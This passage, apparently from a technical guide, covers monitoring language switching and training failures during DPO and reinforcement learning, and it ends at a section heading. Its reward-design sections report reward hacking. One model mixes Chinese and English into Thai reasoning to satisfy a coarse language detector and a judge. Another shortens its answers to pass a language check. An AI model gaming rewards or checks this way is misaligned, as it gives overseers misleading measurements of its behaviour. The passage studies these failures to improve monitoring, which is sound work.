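Running a classifier on the whole prompt can misidentify the language the response should be in. If a 12-word Hebrew question precedes an 800-word English article, the label will be English. The monitor would then pass an English answer and flag the correct Hebrew one. Magistral's comparison avoids this error as long as each mathematics or coding problem is in a single language.

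For a translation request, the expected language is the target language. A request to translate a sentence into French and explain the grammar in English has two expected languages, French for the translation and English for the explanation. Choo and colleagues excluded from one of their test sets any prompt that explicitly asked for another language. This simplifies scoring but leaves the model's behaviour on those requests untested.

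Some users mix languages, and a reply in either language, or in a similar mixture, may suit them. The Language Confusion Benchmark doesn't cover such prompts, or conversations in which the user changes language between turns. A team that serves these users can record the acceptable languages for each prompt and report the results for these prompts separately. A request such as "always answer in Turkish" should apply until the user changes it.

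The rule must also specify whether English technical terms count as errors. Choo and colleagues tested four models in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese before any tuning against language confusion. When they treated English as neutral, 96.7% of answers passed, but when they counted every English word as an error, only 63.3% did. Counting every English word penalises ordinary abbreviations and section headers, while treating all English as neutral would let an answer entirely in English pass. A monitor can avoid both problems by allowing single English terms but requiring each full line to be in the expected language.

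### Related and low-resource languages

Some sentences are correct in two languages. *CHALIS* (2026), a dataset of difficult cases, gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is both Czech and Slovak. No classifier can tell from the sentence alone which language the writer intended.

Varieties of one language cause similar errors. On a test set of translated sentences, only 18% of those that GlotLID labelled as Standard Arabic were Standard Arabic. Many of the others came from regional varieties. Kargaran and colleagues suggest adding up the probabilities of a language's varieties when the distinction doesn't matter. This prevents false alarms between varieties, but the monitor can no longer detect a real switch from one to another. Where that switch matters, a specialised classifier may help. *Robust Language Identification for Romansh Varieties* (2026) presents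 one that separates six varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, with 97% average accuracy on text similar to its training data.

For languages with little training data, whether monitoring works can depend on the language identification tool. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) tested three tools on 200 texts, 40 of them in Somali. The widely used fastText model lid.176 recognised only three of the 40, and GlotLID recognised 29. The older langdetect had the highest F1 score for Somali, though its lead over GlotLID was within the margin of error.

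Coverage also varies widely, from 99 to 1,868 languages among the tools listed in *CommonLID* (2026). Wider coverage isn't always better for monitoring, because each additional language is another possible wrong label. On the Universal Declaration translations, the average F1 score of Google's CLD3 rose from 0.54 to 0.92 when Kargaran and colleagues restricted both the test and the tool's choices to known languages. That gain overstates what a monitor could expect, because a model may switch to a language outside the list, which the tool would then have to mislabel.

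### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real switches are rare. If 50 of 10,000 answers contain a switch, a detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the clean answers will flag about 48 real switches and about 100 clean answers.

| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a switch | 50 | 47.5 |
| Without a switch | 9,950 | 99.5 |
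| Total | 10,000 | 147 |

Only 47.5 of the 147 flags, or 32%, are correct. Kargaran and colleagues give a similar example from data collection, where a 1% false positive rate for a language that makes up 1% of the text can leave half the collected text as noise. *What Language is This?* (2026) notes that misclassified lines can outnumber correct ones for rare languages.

An unintended switching rate of 0.5% is realistic for a good model. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) tested five leading models on languages with non-Latin scripts and found unwanted Latin characters in 0.35% to 1.06% of responses from four of them, and in 5.07% from the fifth.

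Checking line by line makes false alarms more common. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of correct lines and its errors are independent, it flags almost 10% of clean ten-line answers. With the same 50 real switches and the same recall, only about one flagged answer in 20 would then contain a real switch.

A single flag is therefore weak evidence that training has gone wrong, but a change in the flag rate can be informative. Let $s$ be the share of answers with a real switch, $r$ the detector's recall and $q$ its false positive rate. The share of flagged answers is

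$$f = rs + q(1-s)$$

If $r$ and $q$ stay the same between the starting checkpoint and a later one, the change in the flag rate is

$$\Delta f = (r - q)\,\Delta s$$

In the example, language identification flags 1.47% of answers at the start. If real switches rise from 0.5% to 2% of answers, the flag rate rises to 2.88%. This increase of 1.41 percentage points is close to the true increase of 1.5, even though about a third of the later flags are still false.

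The comparison requires the same prompts, sampling settings, cleaning steps and detector at both checkpoints. Even then, $q$ can rise without any unwanted switching if preference tuning changes the kind of text the model writes, for example by making answers longer or adding more English terms. Reading a random sample of flagged answers from both checkpoints shows whether the share of false alarms has changed.

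The comparison also fails when the detector can barely recognise the expected language. With lid.176, a monitor would flag about 37 of every 40 correct Somali answers, so $q$ is 0.925. Even with perfect recall, $r - q$ would be only 0.075, so a 20-percentage-point rise in real switching would increase the flag rate by 1.5 points.

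## Language switching in preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Most measurements of how language switching develops come from reinforcement learning on math problems, where a program checks the final answer but not the reasoning. In several of these training runs, the model earned more reward as it stopped reasoning in the language of the prompt.

### Growth under a reward for correct answers

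*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tracked language switching across the checkpoints of Tina-Open-RS1, a public model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers trained with GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The test used English problems from MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. A response counted as mixed if it switched between English and Chinese at least once outside its formulas.

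| Training step | Mixed responses | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1,200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

The average score over all responses rose from 0.32 to 0.69, with a dip at step 1,200. Up to step 800, mixed responses scored above average, so GRPO would have made them more likely. Once every response in a group mixes languages, there is no monolingual response to compare them with, so the reward does not push the model back toward using one language.

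This explanation is based on a small sample. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that there were 64 responses per checkpoint and that only nine at step 1,200 stayed in one language. The published score differences also match a comparison across all responses at a checkpoint, whereas GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt. If the model mixed languages more often on easy problems, mixed responses would score higher even if mixing didn't help.

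Even with a rate of 100%, the model may have written little Chinese. QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model, switched languages at least once in 77% of its answers to Chinese MATH500 problems, but only 4% of its tokens were in another language. The base model Qwen2.5-32B switched in 15% of its answers, and the version with supervised and preference tuning switched in 9%. Preference tuning may therefore suppress mixing that reinforcement learning later brings back, though these models also differ in other ways.

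Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond English-Centric Training*, found a more complete change. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on mathematics problems in a single language, then tested it on a multilingual version of MATH500. The table shows how often the model responded in the language of the question, and its average accuracy over six languages.

| Model | Chinese questions | German questions | Accuracy |
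|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4% | 94.5% | 30.9% |
| Trained in English | 89.0% | 96.2% | 55.7% |
| Trained in Chinese | 0.0% | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Trained in German | 4.8% | 0.0% | 61.4% |

Training on English problems barely changed the language of the other answers. Training on either Chinese or German problems nearly eliminated both languages, so a monitor that checks only the training language would miss the loss of the other. In Huang and colleagues' German example, the trained model reasons in English but keeps a few German nouns.

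Teaching the model to reason in the target language beforehand does not prevent the return to English. Li, Li and colleagues, whose work on loops appeared earlier, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B until 99.4% of its non-English responses were in the requested language. After 700 steps of PPO with a reward for correctness alone, that share fell to 8.7%. Accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% to 60.5%, although the training reward rose. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss of the target language for a different Qwen3 model and five languages. On average, the share of reasoning lines in the target language fell from 83% to 1%, while accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 21% to 33%.

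A stronger KL penalty might have slowed these changes. The PPO run had no KL penalty, and Huang and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.001. But the penalty would also hinder a wanted change of language, as shown by a method that Wang and colleagues propose later in their paper.

### Whether mixing is a fault or a way to reason

Li, Xin and colleagues argue that language mixing is "a strategic reasoning behavior" and not just a by-product of multilingual training. In QwQ-32B-Preview's Chinese answers, the most common switches were short phrases. For instance, the model wrote "undefined", which is less ambiguous than the Chinese equivalents and takes one token instead of two. It also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "Final Answer". Sometimes it changed language entirely when it got stuck, but it often still failed to solve those problems.

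To test whether switching languages helped, researchers blocked all English words while the model answered Chinese prompts. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points. However, blocking tokens can itself do harm, because it forces the model to produce words it otherwise would not have. On 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, the same restriction improved accuracy. The model was better at these problems in Chinese than in English, yet still tended to switch to English.

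They also prevented or forced a language switch at single positions and checked whether the final answer changed. In 2,144 test cases from MATH500, the intervention made no difference in 79%, helped in 11% and did harm in 10%. Changing any one word early in a long solution can alter the answer, so some of the helpful and harmful cases may be chance. Using a small classifier to predict which switches would help raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on the examination problems, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1 over five splits of the data.

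Other experiments measured the cost of keeping a model to one language during training.

| Work | Model | How it kept the language | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xin and colleagues | QwQ-32B-Preview | Blocked English words | 90.6% | 85.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, trained in Chinese | Instruction in the prompt | 61.3% | 53.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, trained in German | Instruction and reward | 61.4% | 52.0% |
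| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Reward for the whole response | 32.9% | 26.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Gradually rising requirement | 32.9% | 33.0% |
| Li, Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Reward in two phases | 60.5% | 60.1% |

The loss in accuracy ranges from more than nine points to none, so reasoning in one language can't lower accuracy by a fixed amount. The way each team enforced the language explains part of the range. Huang and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct answer and half for the right language. A wrong answer in German then earned as much as a correct one in English, which could lower accuracy even if German were just as good for reasoning. With only an instruction to enforce the language, the German-trained model lost just 0.9 points, but it still never answered German questions in German.

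Wang and colleagues avoided most of the loss of accuracy by changing the language gradually. Their method, PCS, starts from a model trained on solutions with 30% of the steps translated. It adds a small bonus to correct answers in which at least 10% of the lines are in the target language, and raises that threshold towards 95% as the model meets it. A version that rewarded every additional target-language line from the start changed language faster but was less accurate throughout. PCS and the correctness-only run started from different fine-tuned models, so the equal accuracies in the table do not come from a controlled comparison.

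The change of language also increased the KL divergence in the PCS runs. Wang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current model whenever the KL loss exceeded 0.2. After a replacement, measuring the total change requires the original checkpoint, as it does in iterative DPO.

DeepSeek's developers ran an ablation on the language consistency reward for DeepSeek-R1, comparing results with and without it. According to Li, Xin and colleagues, the reward measurably reduced performance, but the developers kept it for the released model. How well the reward worked is less clear. Li, Xin and colleagues ran their own tests and found that DeepSeek-R1 switched languages in 27% of its answers to Chinese problems, compared with 11% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained without the reward. This contradicts DeepSeek's account. Li, Xin and colleagues suggest that greedy decoding may explain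 the difference, and the two models' training also differed in other ways.

The evidence supports the claim that a model stronger in English loses accuracy when a crude rule stops it from using English. It doesn't support the broader claim that mixing languages helps models reason, since much of the "mixing" in these experiments is just a switch back to English. Whether that switch is a fault depends on who reads the reasoning. A student who asks for a worked solution in Arabic can't use one in English, even if the final number is correct.

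### How preference pairs can favour a language by accident

DPO does not use a program to check answers, but its preference pairs can still reward a change of language if the language of a response helps predict which one the annotators chose. This may happen because a stronger model tends to answer in English, or because a judge rates English text more generously.

Suppose a team has 1,000 pairs for Korean prompts and runs language identification on both responses.

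| | Rejected response in Korean | Rejected response in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response in Korean | 780 | 50 |
| Chosen response in English | 150 | 20 |

The 800 pairs on the diagonal give no direct preference for either language, because whatever both responses share cancels in the loss. In the other 200, the English response won three times out of four. If language alone explained those choices, the ideal solution of DPO's objective would multiply the odds of an English answer by

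$$\left(\frac{150}{50}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. A reference model that answers one Korean prompt in 1,000 in English would then do so 98% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 9 and the share stays below 1%. The shift would usually be smaller in practice, because a real run stops well short of the ideal solution and annotators also respond to content. Even so, a fifth of the pairs can have a large effect, and a low $\beta$ increases the risk from an accidental preference.

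Held-out pairs from the same source would share this imbalance, but the team can detect it with little effort by counting the pairs before training. They can then remove the pairs whose responses are in different languages, or add pairs in which a good Korean response is preferred to an equally good English one.

For DPO, the imbalance between chosen and rejected responses matters more than the presence of some English. Imitation learning may tolerate stray English fairly well. In Li, Li and colleagues' audit of their fine-tuning data, a judge found moderate or severe English residue in 16% of the Arabic solutions, yet the fine-tuned model reasoned in Arabic 98.4% of the time.

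### Correcting whole responses or single tokens

A team can also use preference tuning to reduce switching by pairing a clean chosen response with a mixed rejected one. Lee and colleagues did this in 2025 with ORPO, which adds a preference term to the supervised fine-tuning loss and needs no reference model. A mixed response may be good apart from one word, but DPO and ORPO push down the probability of the entire response, including the correct parts.

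Choo and colleagues designed TLPO to correct only the word that went wrong. The model writes a response, and a script-based detector finds the first token in the wrong language. TLPO then takes the 16 tokens that the model considers most likely at that position and generates three more tokens after each, because some characters span several tokens. The detector marks each candidate as acceptable or not. Candidate $i$, with current probability $p_i$ and reward $R_i$, gets the weight

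$$A_i = \frac{p_i\,(R_i - \mu)}{Z}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward weighted by probability, and $Z$ scales the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. A positive weight makes a token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

In an example with three candidate tokens, two are Korean, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and one is Ukrainian, with a probability of 0.2. The Korean tokens earn a reward of 1 and the Ukrainian token earns 0, so $\mu$ is 0.8. The weights are then 0.375, 0.125 and −0.5. The Korean tokens' weights have the same three-to-one ratio as their probabilities, which helps preserve the model's choice between acceptable words.

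Choo and colleagues compared the methods on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. The pass rate is the share of responses with no word in the wrong language. General accuracy is the average score on ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and reasoning.

| Method | Pass rate, English allowed | General accuracy | Pass rate, English forbidden | General accuracy |
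|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

With English allowed, DPO halved the failure rate but lowered general accuracy by 2.4 points. ORPO reduced the failure rate less and lowered accuracy more. Supervised fine-tuning reduced language confusion almost as much as TLPO but lowered accuracy by 7.6 points, so a team that measured only language confusion would have ranked the two about equal. When any English counted as an error, every method lowered accuracy, and supervised fine-tuning also lowered the pass rate.

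In a test of TLPO with eight candidate tokens, three of them in the wrong language, wrong-language tokens outside the candidate list also became less likely. The model's shared parameters spread this useful change, just as they can spread damage.

The pass rates rely on the same kind of script check that guided TLPO's training, so they don't measure whether TLPO reduced switches that such a check misses. All four languages use non-Latin scripts, and the method would need a different detector for French or Spanish.

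### When the check becomes a reward

A detector that works well on ordinary text can fail once training rewards the model for passing it. Choo and colleagues tried GRPO with a reward of +1 for a response without language confusion and −1 for any other. The responses kept getting shorter, and the researchers dropped GRPO from the comparison.

A likely reason is that short responses pass more often, as noted in the previous section, because they have fewer places where the language could switch. The model can therefore get more reward by writing less, without becoming better at keeping to the language. The pass rate would then be misleading even if the detector classified every response correctly.

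In the first phase of their two-phase reward, Li, Li and colleagues combined correctness and language by addition:

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the response is in the target language. Wrong answers received 44% to 82% of the total reward in the recorded steps, with an early peak of 92%. Shares this large are easy to reach when problems are hard. For example, if one answer in ten is correct and all answers are in the target language, correct answers contribute 0.10 to the mean reward and wrong ones contribute 0.27, or 73% of the total.

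PPO compares each reward with the expected reward, so a bonus that every response earns largely cancels, and the 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% of the learning favoured wrong answers. A correct answer still scored 0.7 more than a wrong one in the same language. The damage to monitoring is clearer, because the mean reward can rise from 0.07 to 0.37 through language alone while accuracy stays at 10%. Logging correctness and language separately would reveal this.

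For the second phase, they changed the reward to

$$R = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

so that a wrong answer earns nothing. PCS also reserves its language bonus for correct answers. Late in the additive phase, 20.5% of training responses were correct and in the target language, compared with 43.8% late in the second phase. The second phase continued from the first with a larger batch and a shorter length limit, so the new formula may not explain the whole increase.

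Even the final model did not reliably follow instructions about which language to use. It answered in Russian every time when both the problem and the instruction were in Russian. But with an English problem and an instruction to reason in Russian, it complied in only 9.2% of 120 samples, down from 94.2% before reinforcement learning. Every training prompt had been entirely in one language, so the reward never depended on this ability.

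Wang and colleagues describe a case where the model seems to have exploited the language detector. They reproduced M-Thinker, the method from *Think Natively*, which rewards a response for its overall language and for how closely a judge model rates its reasoning as matching English reasoning. The Thai reasoning they print mixes Thai words with Chinese, English and fragments of formulas. They conclude that the model used its stronger languages to score well with the judge model and added enough Thai to pass a coarse check. Rewarding only the overall language was largely effective in their experiments, so the problem appeared when a second reward conflicted with it.

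Results under stricter scoring support this interpretation. The next table shows how often responses from 8-billion-parameter models were correct and had the required share of reasoning lines in the target language.

| Training reward | At least 80% of lines | At least 95% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and overall language | 31.6% | 27.2% |
| M-Thinker | 38.2% | 22.9% |
| PCS | 37.9% | 34.3% |

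M-Thinker ranked first at the looser threshold and last at the stricter one. This comparison favours PCS somewhat, because the evaluation used the same line-by-line score, from the tool langdetect, that PCS was trained on. The score gives each line only one label, so it could also miss lines that mix Thai and English in either method's output.

### Monitoring with a different detector

If the monitor uses the same detector as the reward, any output that exploits the detector to earn reward also improves the monitor's reading. A team that rewards the language of the whole response can monitor individual lines and scripts instead. If the reward already works line by line, a classifier trained on different data or a speaker of the language can check a sample. Li, Li and colleagues had a judge model score 609 non-English responses without showing it the labels from their automatic tool. The judge's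 scores and the tool's correlated at 0.98, which is good evidence that the tool still measured language after training.

Comparing the two detectors' pass rates helps show whether the model is keeping to the language. Suppose the reward's detector passes 90% of responses at the start and the monitoring detector passes 85%. If the figures later reach 99% and 70%, the model has probably learned to satisfy the reward's detector without keeping to the language. If both reach 98%, the improvement is more likely to be real, provided that response length and accuracy have held up. Those need checking because the second detector would also pass a model that had only learned to write less.

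## Setting sampling schedules, thresholds and responses

Language checks, repetition counts and KL estimates need fresh text from the current checkpoint. A team has to decide how often to generate it, how many responses to sample and how large a change in these measurements should interrupt training. None of the experiments described so far tested a complete procedure for making these decisions, so the procedure below combines their findings with arithmetic.

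### What to record and when

| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before training | 2,000 responses from the starting checkpoint, scored with every check |
| Every logging step | Loss, chosen and rejected rewards separately, log-probabilities (summed and per token), response lengths in the batch, gradient norm |
| Every 20 updates up to update 200, then every 50 | 300 new responses: share at the length limit, repetition, language, length, top-10 entropy and KL |
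| At checkpoints the team might keep | At least 500 responses compared by a judge, plus tests for each task |

This schedule gives 40 checks over 1,700 updates. The checks are more frequent early in the run because win rate in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs often peaked after about 180 updates.

von Csefalvay (2025), in *The post-training instrument cluster*, lists the names under which TRL logs many of these quantities. The length metrics on that list come from online trainers, so a DPO run needs its own sampling code. Monitoring code also needs testing. von Csefalvay's sample code puts chosen rewards and margins into one list before fitting a trend, so the trend mixes two quantities.

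Each check is more useful if the team can return to the checkpoint it describes, but saving takes time. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that a training step of about 735 seconds took 965 when it coincided with a save. Verma advises keeping only the latest two checkpoints on the training machine, with copies in remote storage. If the team saves every 50 updates, a fault that goes unnoticed for 100 updates would affect both local checkpoints, and the team would need an older remote copy.

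### What a check costs

Suppose a team tunes a 14-billion-parameter model on batches of 64 pairs, and each prompt and response together have 500 tokens. One DPO update processes 64,000 tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and the frozen reference model takes about two, for a total of $7.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations. At a sustained $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, the update takes 18 seconds of GPU time.

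A check with 300 responses of 400 tokens each generates 120,000 tokens. Verma gives about 97 tokens per second for a model of this size on one H100 GPU, which is typical of answering one request at a time. Software that answers many requests together is much faster, and the second row assumes 2,000 tokens per second.

| Generation speed | GPU time per check | Equivalent in updates | 40 checks as a share of training time |
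|---|---|---|---|
| 97 tokens/s | 21 minutes | 69 | 162% |
| 2,000 tokens/s | 1 minute | 3.4 | 8% |

Estimating KL adds about as much computation per check as 1.2 updates, because both models must process the prompts and responses. Broken checkpoints take longer to sample. If all 300 responses ran to a limit of 2,048 tokens, the check would take about five times as long, so an unusually slow check is a reason to look at the outputs.

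### How many responses, and to which prompts

If a share $p$ of outputs fail, the probability of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent samples is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs in 1% of outputs has a 0.87 probability of appearing at least once in 200 samples and a 0.95 probability in 300. For a failure that occurs in 0.1% of outputs, the probability is only 0.26 with 300 samples, and reaching 0.95 takes about 3,000.

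These figures assume that each sample has its own prompt. Ten responses to each of 30 prompts also give 300 samples, but if the model fails only on a particular 1% of prompts, there is a 26% chance that the 30 include at least one of those prompts.

Using the same prompts at every check makes checkpoints easier to compare, because prompt difficulty doesn't vary between them. But if 1% of prompts trigger a failure, a fixed set of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and repeating the set 40 times doesn't reduce that chance. A reasonable compromise is to use 200 fixed prompts and 100 new ones at each check. After ten checks, the team has tried 1,000 new prompts and is almost certain to have seen the failure.

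The prompts should cover every language and task the model serves, including those missing from the preference data. For example, training on Chinese mathematics problems also stopped Huang and colleagues' model from answering in German. If the team samples in proportion to traffic, a language with 2% of requests gets six prompts out of 300. A fault in 10% of that language's answers would have a 47% chance of appearing in a given check. Dividing the 300 prompts equally among 12 languages gives each 25 and raises the chance to 93%. The team can weight the results by traffic when it needs an overall rate.

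A single check can't include enough prompts to test each combination of language and task thoroughly. Twelve languages and five tasks make 60 combinations, and five prompts for each can reveal total failure in one combination but not a modest rise in failures. Pooling results from several checks helps detect smaller changes, and the team can wait to run a larger test of each combination until it has a checkpoint it might release.

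### Limits from the starting checkpoint and healthy runs

The starting checkpoint provides the baseline for failures that should stay rare. Suppose 20 of its 2,000 responses reach the length limit, a rate of 1%. A later check of 300 responses should find about three that do. If the rate hasn't changed, an alarm set at eight or more has a 1.1% chance of going off. The chance is 68% if the rate rises to 3%, and 98% if it rises to 5%.

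KL, response length and the chosen reward need a different baseline because they change in good runs too. The team can compare each value with values at the same update in earlier runs whose outputs people have read and approved. If it has $k$ such runs and the new one is equally healthy, the new run has the highest value of all with probability

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A limit set at the highest value from five earlier runs has a 17% false-alarm rate at each update. Lowering that rate to 1% would take 99 earlier runs. Most teams have only a handful, so crossing such a limit justifies reading the outputs but not stopping the run.

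A slow drift can stay below any single limit. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026), a study of models that learn from unlabelled data, uses three standard methods for detecting changes over time, with thresholds set on control runs. One of these methods, CUSUM, keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0, \; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

Here $z_t$ is the number of standard deviations by which the new value exceeds the healthy average, and 0.5 is an illustrative allowance for noise. If the alarm is set at $S_t = 4$, eight consecutive values one standard deviation above that average are enough to trigger it.

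### Why a copied threshold fails

Verma and von Csefalvay both suggest 0.5 as a starting limit for KL. The HyPO models described earlier, which wrote better summaries than plain DPO, ended with a KL of 27 and 49 nats per response. Their summaries had at most 53 tokens, so their KL per token was at least 0.51 nats. A limit of 0.5 would have flagged the better method whether KL was measured per response or per token.

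von Csefalvay also recommends investigating any change of more than 30% in mean response length. In Park and colleagues' DPO runs on HH-RLHF, length had nearly doubled by the time win rate peaked, so the alarm would have come while the judge's scores were still improving.

Entropy limits may not carry over between runs of the same model. Verma suggests a minimum of 0.10. One of Verma's search agents, built on Qwen3-4B, started at 0.188, while another held between 0.64 and 0.73. The suggested minimum is therefore about half the first agent's starting entropy and about a seventh of the second agent's usual level. Verma describes such limits as starting points and recommends that teams calibrate them on their own stable runs.

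A relative limit adjusts for the starting value but still needs calibration. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) flags a reinforcement learning run if entropy has fallen by more than half by step 150. Its cut-offs come from one series of Qwen models, and for other models it claims only that lower entropy before reinforcement learning is associated with worse results afterwards.

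### False alarms over a whole run

Running six checks at each of 40 checkpoints gives 240 chances for a false alarm. If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.99^{240}$, or 0.91. The expected number is 2.4, whether or not the checks are independent. Correlated checks, such as length and KL, tend to produce several false alarms together and then none for a long time.

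Stricter limits would reduce false alarms but miss more real failures. It is usually better to draw a second sample from the same checkpoint, with new prompts, as soon as an alarm occurs. A false alarm has only a 1% chance of recurring in the second sample, so the expected number over the run falls from 2.4 to 0.024. Resampling adds two or three checks per run. Waiting for the next scheduled check would also filter out noise, but training would continue for another 50 updates.

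### How much warning to expect

Verma claims that most failed reinforcement learning runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks down. The signs include falling entropy, spikes in KL or gradient norm, and shrinking reward differences between responses to the same prompt. The chapter making this claim contains no run data, and the cases elsewhere in the book support a shorter warning period.

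In four search-agent runs, the number of search steps per question became erratic about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma lists one of the four as crashed or unstable, one as out of memory and one as having learned nothing, so it is unclear how many of them had a drop in reward.

One coding agent's entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in 30 steps. Verma suggests intervening after about ten consecutive steps below 0.10. If the decline was steady, entropy crossed 0.10 around step 25, so this rule would have triggered around step 35, after the collapse.

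The reward may also be a poor reference point. Verma estimates that it trails the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps. A signal that moves 30 to 100 steps before the reward might then coincide with the decline in ability instead of predicting it.

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an earlier warning in repeated rounds of GRPO. A metric the paper calls polarization rose from 0.054 to 0.195 one full round before performance collapsed. Meanwhile, the reward kept rising, from 0.24 to 0.66 over several rounds. This is a single sequence of rounds, so we can't tell how often the metric would rise in a sequence that doesn't collapse.

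None of this evidence comes from DPO on stored pairs, and there are good reasons to doubt that the lead times carry over. In online reinforcement learning, a model that writes less varied text then trains on that text, which can speed up the collapse. DPO lacks this feedback because stored pairs stay the same whatever the model writes. It also has no reward for sampled responses, so the warning based on variation in those rewards isn't available. Step counts also aren't directly comparable when the batch size, learning rate and loss differ.

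The closest offline evidence of an early warning sign is the turn in entropy that Shi and colleagues reported, but they did not show that it came before the fall in quality. A DPO team should therefore plan for no advance warning and rely on frequent checks and saved checkpoints to limit how much training it loses.

### An invented run, from alarm to decision

In this invented example, a team takes the 14-billion-parameter model from the cost estimate and tunes it on 54,400 pairs for two epochs, or 1,700 updates, with $\beta = 0.1$. The team samples 25 prompts in each of 12 languages at every check.

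At update 250, 11 of 300 responses reach the length limit, above the alarm level of eight. Loss, margins and held-out accuracy look normal. The team pauses training and samples 300 new prompts, and 12 of them produce responses that reach the limit.

Before reading the samples, an engineer confirms that the sampling code has loaded the right checkpoint and uses the same chat template as training, which is the formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. Verma warns that a mismatch can make formatting errors common in evaluation but absent in training.

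The settings are correct, so the team reads all 23 responses. Seventeen are in Korean, out of 50 Korean responses in total, and each of the 17 answers the question and then repeats its closing sentence. The other six are long but sensible, and their rate of about 1% matches the baseline.

To date the problem, the team runs 100 Korean prompts through earlier checkpoints.

| Update | 0 | 100 | 160 | 200 | 250 |
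|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean responses at the length limit | 1 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 34 |

The overall alarm did not trigger at update 200, although the fault was already growing. A separate limit for each language, set at three failures among 25 responses, would have detected the fault at that update with probability 0.70. Across 12 languages and 40 checks, that limit would cause about one false alarm per run.

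The team then looks at the Korean pairs. A preparation script had truncated all responses to 1,024 tokens, which removed the endings of 1,300 of the 2,000 chosen responses. Most rejected responses were shorter and kept their endings. Training therefore lowered the probability of the end token after rejected responses without raising it after many chosen ones. The held-out pairs went through the same script, so the team could not use them to detect the fault.

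Continuing the run would make the loops worse. A lower learning rate or higher beta might slow the damage, but the truncated pairs would still discourage the model from stopping. The team removes those pairs and restarts from the beginning, which repeats 75 minutes of GPU time. In a more expensive run, the team might restart from update 100 instead, although the model had already trained on some of the faulty pairs by then.

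At update 250 of the new run, one of 100 Korean responses reaches the limit. The team still keeps the extra Korean checks running for several hundred updates, because some changes only delay a failure. Verma describes a change to a search agent's clipping rule that delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

### Choosing between the possible responses

Other findings would have called for different decisions.

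| What the team finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The second sample is normal and the outputs read well | Continue and record a false alarm |
| The metric has changed but the outputs are as good or better | Continue and revise the limit |
| Failures follow one language, source or format in the pairs | Repair the pairs, then roll back or restart |
| Outputs are worse on many kinds of prompt, with no fault in the data | Roll back, then try a higher beta or a lower learning rate |
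| Outputs worsen suddenly after a gradient spike | Roll back to before the spike, inspect the batch, then try a lower learning rate |

Raising beta without rolling back to an earlier checkpoint can nearly stop training on pairs that have already moved far in the right direction, and push harder on pairs that have moved in the wrong direction, some of which may be mislabelled. It doesn't pull a damaged model back towards its reference. For example, if a pair's log-probabilities have moved apart by 30 nats in the right direction, doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises its margin $m$ from 3 to 6 and cuts its gradient weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, from 0.0047 to 0.0005. For a pair that has moved 20 nats in the wrong direction, the same change raises the weight from 0.088 to 0.196.

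Verma recommends changing one thing per run so that the team can tell what worked. This is hard in practice. For the sixth version of the coding agent, Verma changed the learning rate and its schedule, the clipping, the KL coefficient and the number of turns. The run stayed stable until step 146, but the agent did not learn to fix more bugs, so a change that stops an alarm has not necessarily succeeded.

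### How public reports describe choosing a checkpoint

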